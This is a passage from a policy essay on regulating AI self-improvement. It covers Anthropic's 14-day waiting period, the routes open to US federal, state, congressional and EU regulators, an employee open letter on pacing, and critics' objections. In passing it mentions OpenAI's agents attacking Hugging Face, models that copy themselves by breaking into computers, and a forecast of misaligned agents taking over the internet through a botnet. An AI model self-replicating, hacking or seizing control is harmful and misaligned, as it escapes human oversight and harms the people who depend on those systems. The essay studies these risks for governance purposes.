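- During the wait, Anthropic will not apply the model to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".
- The restriction ends after 14 days, without any further condition.

Anthropic can still use the model for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, with narrow exceptions for safety and alignment testing, as NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports.

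This avoids the question of how much AI help is too much. An inspector would only have to find out which model the researchers used, when and for what purpose. The model and date are matters of record, but the purpose is harder to establish, because a better way of training a model to follow instructions could count as safety work or as a capability improvement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic draws this line for itself and that outsiders have no calendar to check the wait against.

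The wording leaves other gaps. The waiting period starts after training, so a company might use an unfinished version of the model before then. It can also keep using the previous model during the waiting period.

Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop rather than slow down, objects that 14 days is hopelessly short. He assumes, as an optimistic case, that AI would need six more generations after self-improvement takes off to reach the level he fears, so the 14-day waits would add 84 days in total. On the same assumption, the wait Amodei wants from Congress would add between 360 and 540 days, or less if researchers used older models well in the meantime.

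In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On Häggström's assumption, his proposed law might barely provide one extra year, and his company's experiment would provide far less. The experiment could still show whether such a rule is workable.

A 14-day waiting period isn't yet a red line, because the company may use the model once the period ends, whatever it has learned in the meantime. To bring the rule closer to the Beijing text, a legislator could require a named person outside the research team to approve the model's use at the end of the wait, and forbid that use if the model had failed the copying test. "Approval" would then mean a signed decision, based on evidence, for which someone could be held responsible.

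Others have proposed limiting the pace of progress instead of the use of a particular model. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company determine how fast it can safely advance and promise not to go faster. It makes an exception for a company that would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, which might excuse every company in practice. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would control when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. This comes closest to a red line, but regulators would have to measure general capability, which is harder than checking a date.

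### The line on four routes

The table takes the draft above, with its copying test and its approval after a waiting period, to each kind of government.

| Route | Receive | Measure | Enforce | Negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal executive | Partly. CAISSI accepts comments on test methods, but its mandate doesn't mention self-improvement. | Partly. CAISSI could test for copying, but the classified benchmark covers only hacking. | No. No statute forbids either ability, and export controls restrict only foreigners' access. | Partly. The talks with China cover incidents and human control, but no known limit on AI research. |
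| States | Yes. Legislators and California's expert group can consider it. | No. States have no testers of their own and depend on what developers report. | Partly. California can hold a developer to its own published limit, but no state bans either ability. | No. A state can match a foreign rule but cannot make a treaty. |
| Congress | Yes. Any member can introduce it as a bill. | Not yet. Congress would have to pay for the tests and order an agency to run them. | Not yet. A ban needs Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override his veto. | No. Congress can call for talks, but the president decides whether to hold them. |
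| European Union | Yes. Researchers can take evidence to the Commission's scientific panel. | Partly. The Commission can evaluate models on its market, but not most of those that stay inside a laboratory. | Partly. It can have a model withdrawn from Europe, but it cannot stop research in California. | Partly. It can seek agreement with willing countries but cannot commit Washington. |

The copying half does fairly well outside Washington, where British testers already have a method and the European code of practice already covers self-replication.

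The improvement half of the red line is harder to cover because self-improvement happens inside the company, before release. Congress is the most promising route for it, because the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would have extended to development and internal use, and the new version of the bill would require audits of recursive self-improvement.

### What insiders ask of Washington

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of the companies that would have to obey such a rule published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

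The letter's full text appears in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi. The signatories' reason, which resembles the scientists' case for dialogue, is that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

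The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both their companies endorsed the request. An early count found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory, or about 10, 3 and 2 percent of their employees, based on staff numbers on LinkedIn. Senior researchers are unusually well represented on the list.

It is also a request for preparation, which people can support for different reasons. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser now at OpenAI, signed because he thinks there must be a plan in case one is ever needed. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, complained that the signatories were "softpedaling" the danger. He has a point about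 the wording, but a blunter text would probably have lost many of the signatures that make this one useful evidence.

Amodei was more specific in September. He wrote that self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, developers in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step. The second could break antitrust law if it involved competitors agreeing to restrict their output, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of it would need government support.

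By November, Amodei was asking for a statute. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) listed five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the speed limit, and a general power to pace the frontier. According to NTV, the last would let authorities halt the training or use of very capable models that fail safety standards. He still regards a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". But the head of a frontier company has now asked for officials to have the power to stop a model, which the White House Accord doesn't give them.

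Some outsiders distrust Anthropic as the source. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of the diagnosis but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that an earlier Anthropic proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Their suspicion is a good reason not to let Anthropic define the rule's exceptions, but a weaker reason to reject a rule that would bind Anthropic too.

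### Strategy one: national security

Scientists could restate their red lines as matters of national security and work with the Trump administration. OpenAI takes roughly this approach. It says it hopes to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government". Ball adds that an agreement between the United States and China alone would be enough to start coordination. The employees similarly framed their request as an extension of existing federal work on monitoring new models.

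The case for this route is that only the administration can negotiate with Beijing, and it is already doing so. It also controls the classified tests and could act before any new law passes. One modest request would even fit its dislike of regulation. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, could announce which safety agreements between competitors it would not challenge under antitrust law. That would cost the government almost nothing, though the Justice Department, which brings criminal antitrust cases, would have to give a similar assurance.

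The main objection is that only the lines on cyberattacks and weapons may survive the translation. The line on self-copying might survive too, since a model that breaks into computers to install itself looks like a hacking threat. The line on self-improvement almost certainly would not, because an official who believes that America must be first would see AI that speeds up AI research as an advantage to protect. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

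The framing may also make agreement with China harder. Guest and colleagues warned in 2023 that people often treat national security as zero-sum, which draws attention to competition and away from accidents that could hurt everyone. The reaction to Amodei's September essay supports their warning. He paired his call for coordination with tighter chip controls, and China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

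### Strategy two: states and allies

A second group would build rules wherever a government is willing. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants middle powers to act together, and The Future Society has promoted red lines through a coalition of governments and experts. Within the United States, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add regular risk reports and reviews by independent evaluators to the disclosures that California and New York already require. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposes broad preemption of state laws.

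These governments can make binding rules without Trump's consent, and each new rule gives the next legislature something to copy, as California's did for New York and Illinois. The London experts suggested that regulators could also start by checking whether companies keep the limits they have set for themselves. For the Beijing line, this would mean asking Anthropic to put its 14-day wait in the safety framework it publishes under California law. The state could then sue if Anthropic ignored the wait, although the company could still change its promise.

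But neither California nor the European Union has authority over American foreign policy. That is a serious gap for this red line in particular, because companies and countries resist slowing their research mainly for fear that others won't slow theirs. California could impose a 90-day wait on every developer in the state, but it would have nothing to offer Beijing in return for the same wait in China. Carney could negotiate with Beijing but could not promise that OpenAI would comply. A state rule on copying mostly avoids this problem, since a company gives up little by obeying it alone.

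### Strategy three: a later government

Scientists could also assume that Trump will not adopt a limit on self-improvement, and prepare for a Congress or a president who might. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published an international programme called *AI 2040: Plan A* and now also proposes starting with domestic regulation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is writing policy recommendations on self-improvement for people who work in US policy, as Noahpinion explains in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*

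Governments often act quickly after a shock and use whatever text is ready. Trump signed his June order within two months of the Mythos preview, and the employees' statement appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The blogger thezvi, who supports that statement, argues that coordination will be impossible or much worse if nobody lays the groundwork before it becomes urgent. This preparation takes little effort and also helps the other strategies, because British testers and future senators could both use a good copying test.

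A plan that relied entirely on the next president would have to wait until January 2029. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast may be too early, and he sells the technology. But if he is right, the danger begins between March and September 2027, and the plan would leave more than a year uncovered.

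In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes the general complaint that political institutions are slow, comparing them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Drafts also go out of date. The London participants warned that a threshold based on computing power fails once developers can get the same abilities from less of it, so a text written today would need revising before a president could sign it in 2029.

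Democrats could put a copying test and a waiting period into a bill within weeks of taking control of the new Congress, though Trump could veto it. Scientists who have a precise draft ready by then could make a first attempt at the third strategy without most of its delay. They could send the copying test to CAISI and California at the same time, since the strategies don't exclude one another.

### The wrong instrument?

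Some critics would reject the draft even if its terms were well defined. Liu Chong, the Chinese analyst who prefers graded levels of risk, would probably accept the copying test as one level among several. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, disagrees more deeply. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argues against trying to slow self-improvement and wants it "open" to as many people as possible. He worries that the leading company will use its best model for its own research while denying that use to others, and so become too powerful for anyone to challenge.

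Howard adds that anyone who does want a slowdown should bar only the top laboratory from using its top model on frontier research, and let everyone else use it. He claims that the frontier would then stand still by definition, but it would still move, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. That rival would then have to stop as the new leader, and a third company could do the same.

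His concern about power is harder to answer. A rule that allows self-improvement with human approval gives whoever approves it a great deal of influence. If that person works for the developer, the company can keep its strongest model to itself and still comply. If that person is a federal official, a company's relationship with the president could affect the decision, as the Mythos affair suggests. Wider access would reduce that influence but also give more people models that might copy themselves.

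Casar, the co-sponsor of the ban on superintelligence, makes the opposite objection. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he answered Amodei's November essay by insisting that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". His ban would spare officials from approving dangerous research case by case. But they would still need much the same tests of copying and self-improvement to recognise a forbidden system before a company finished building it.
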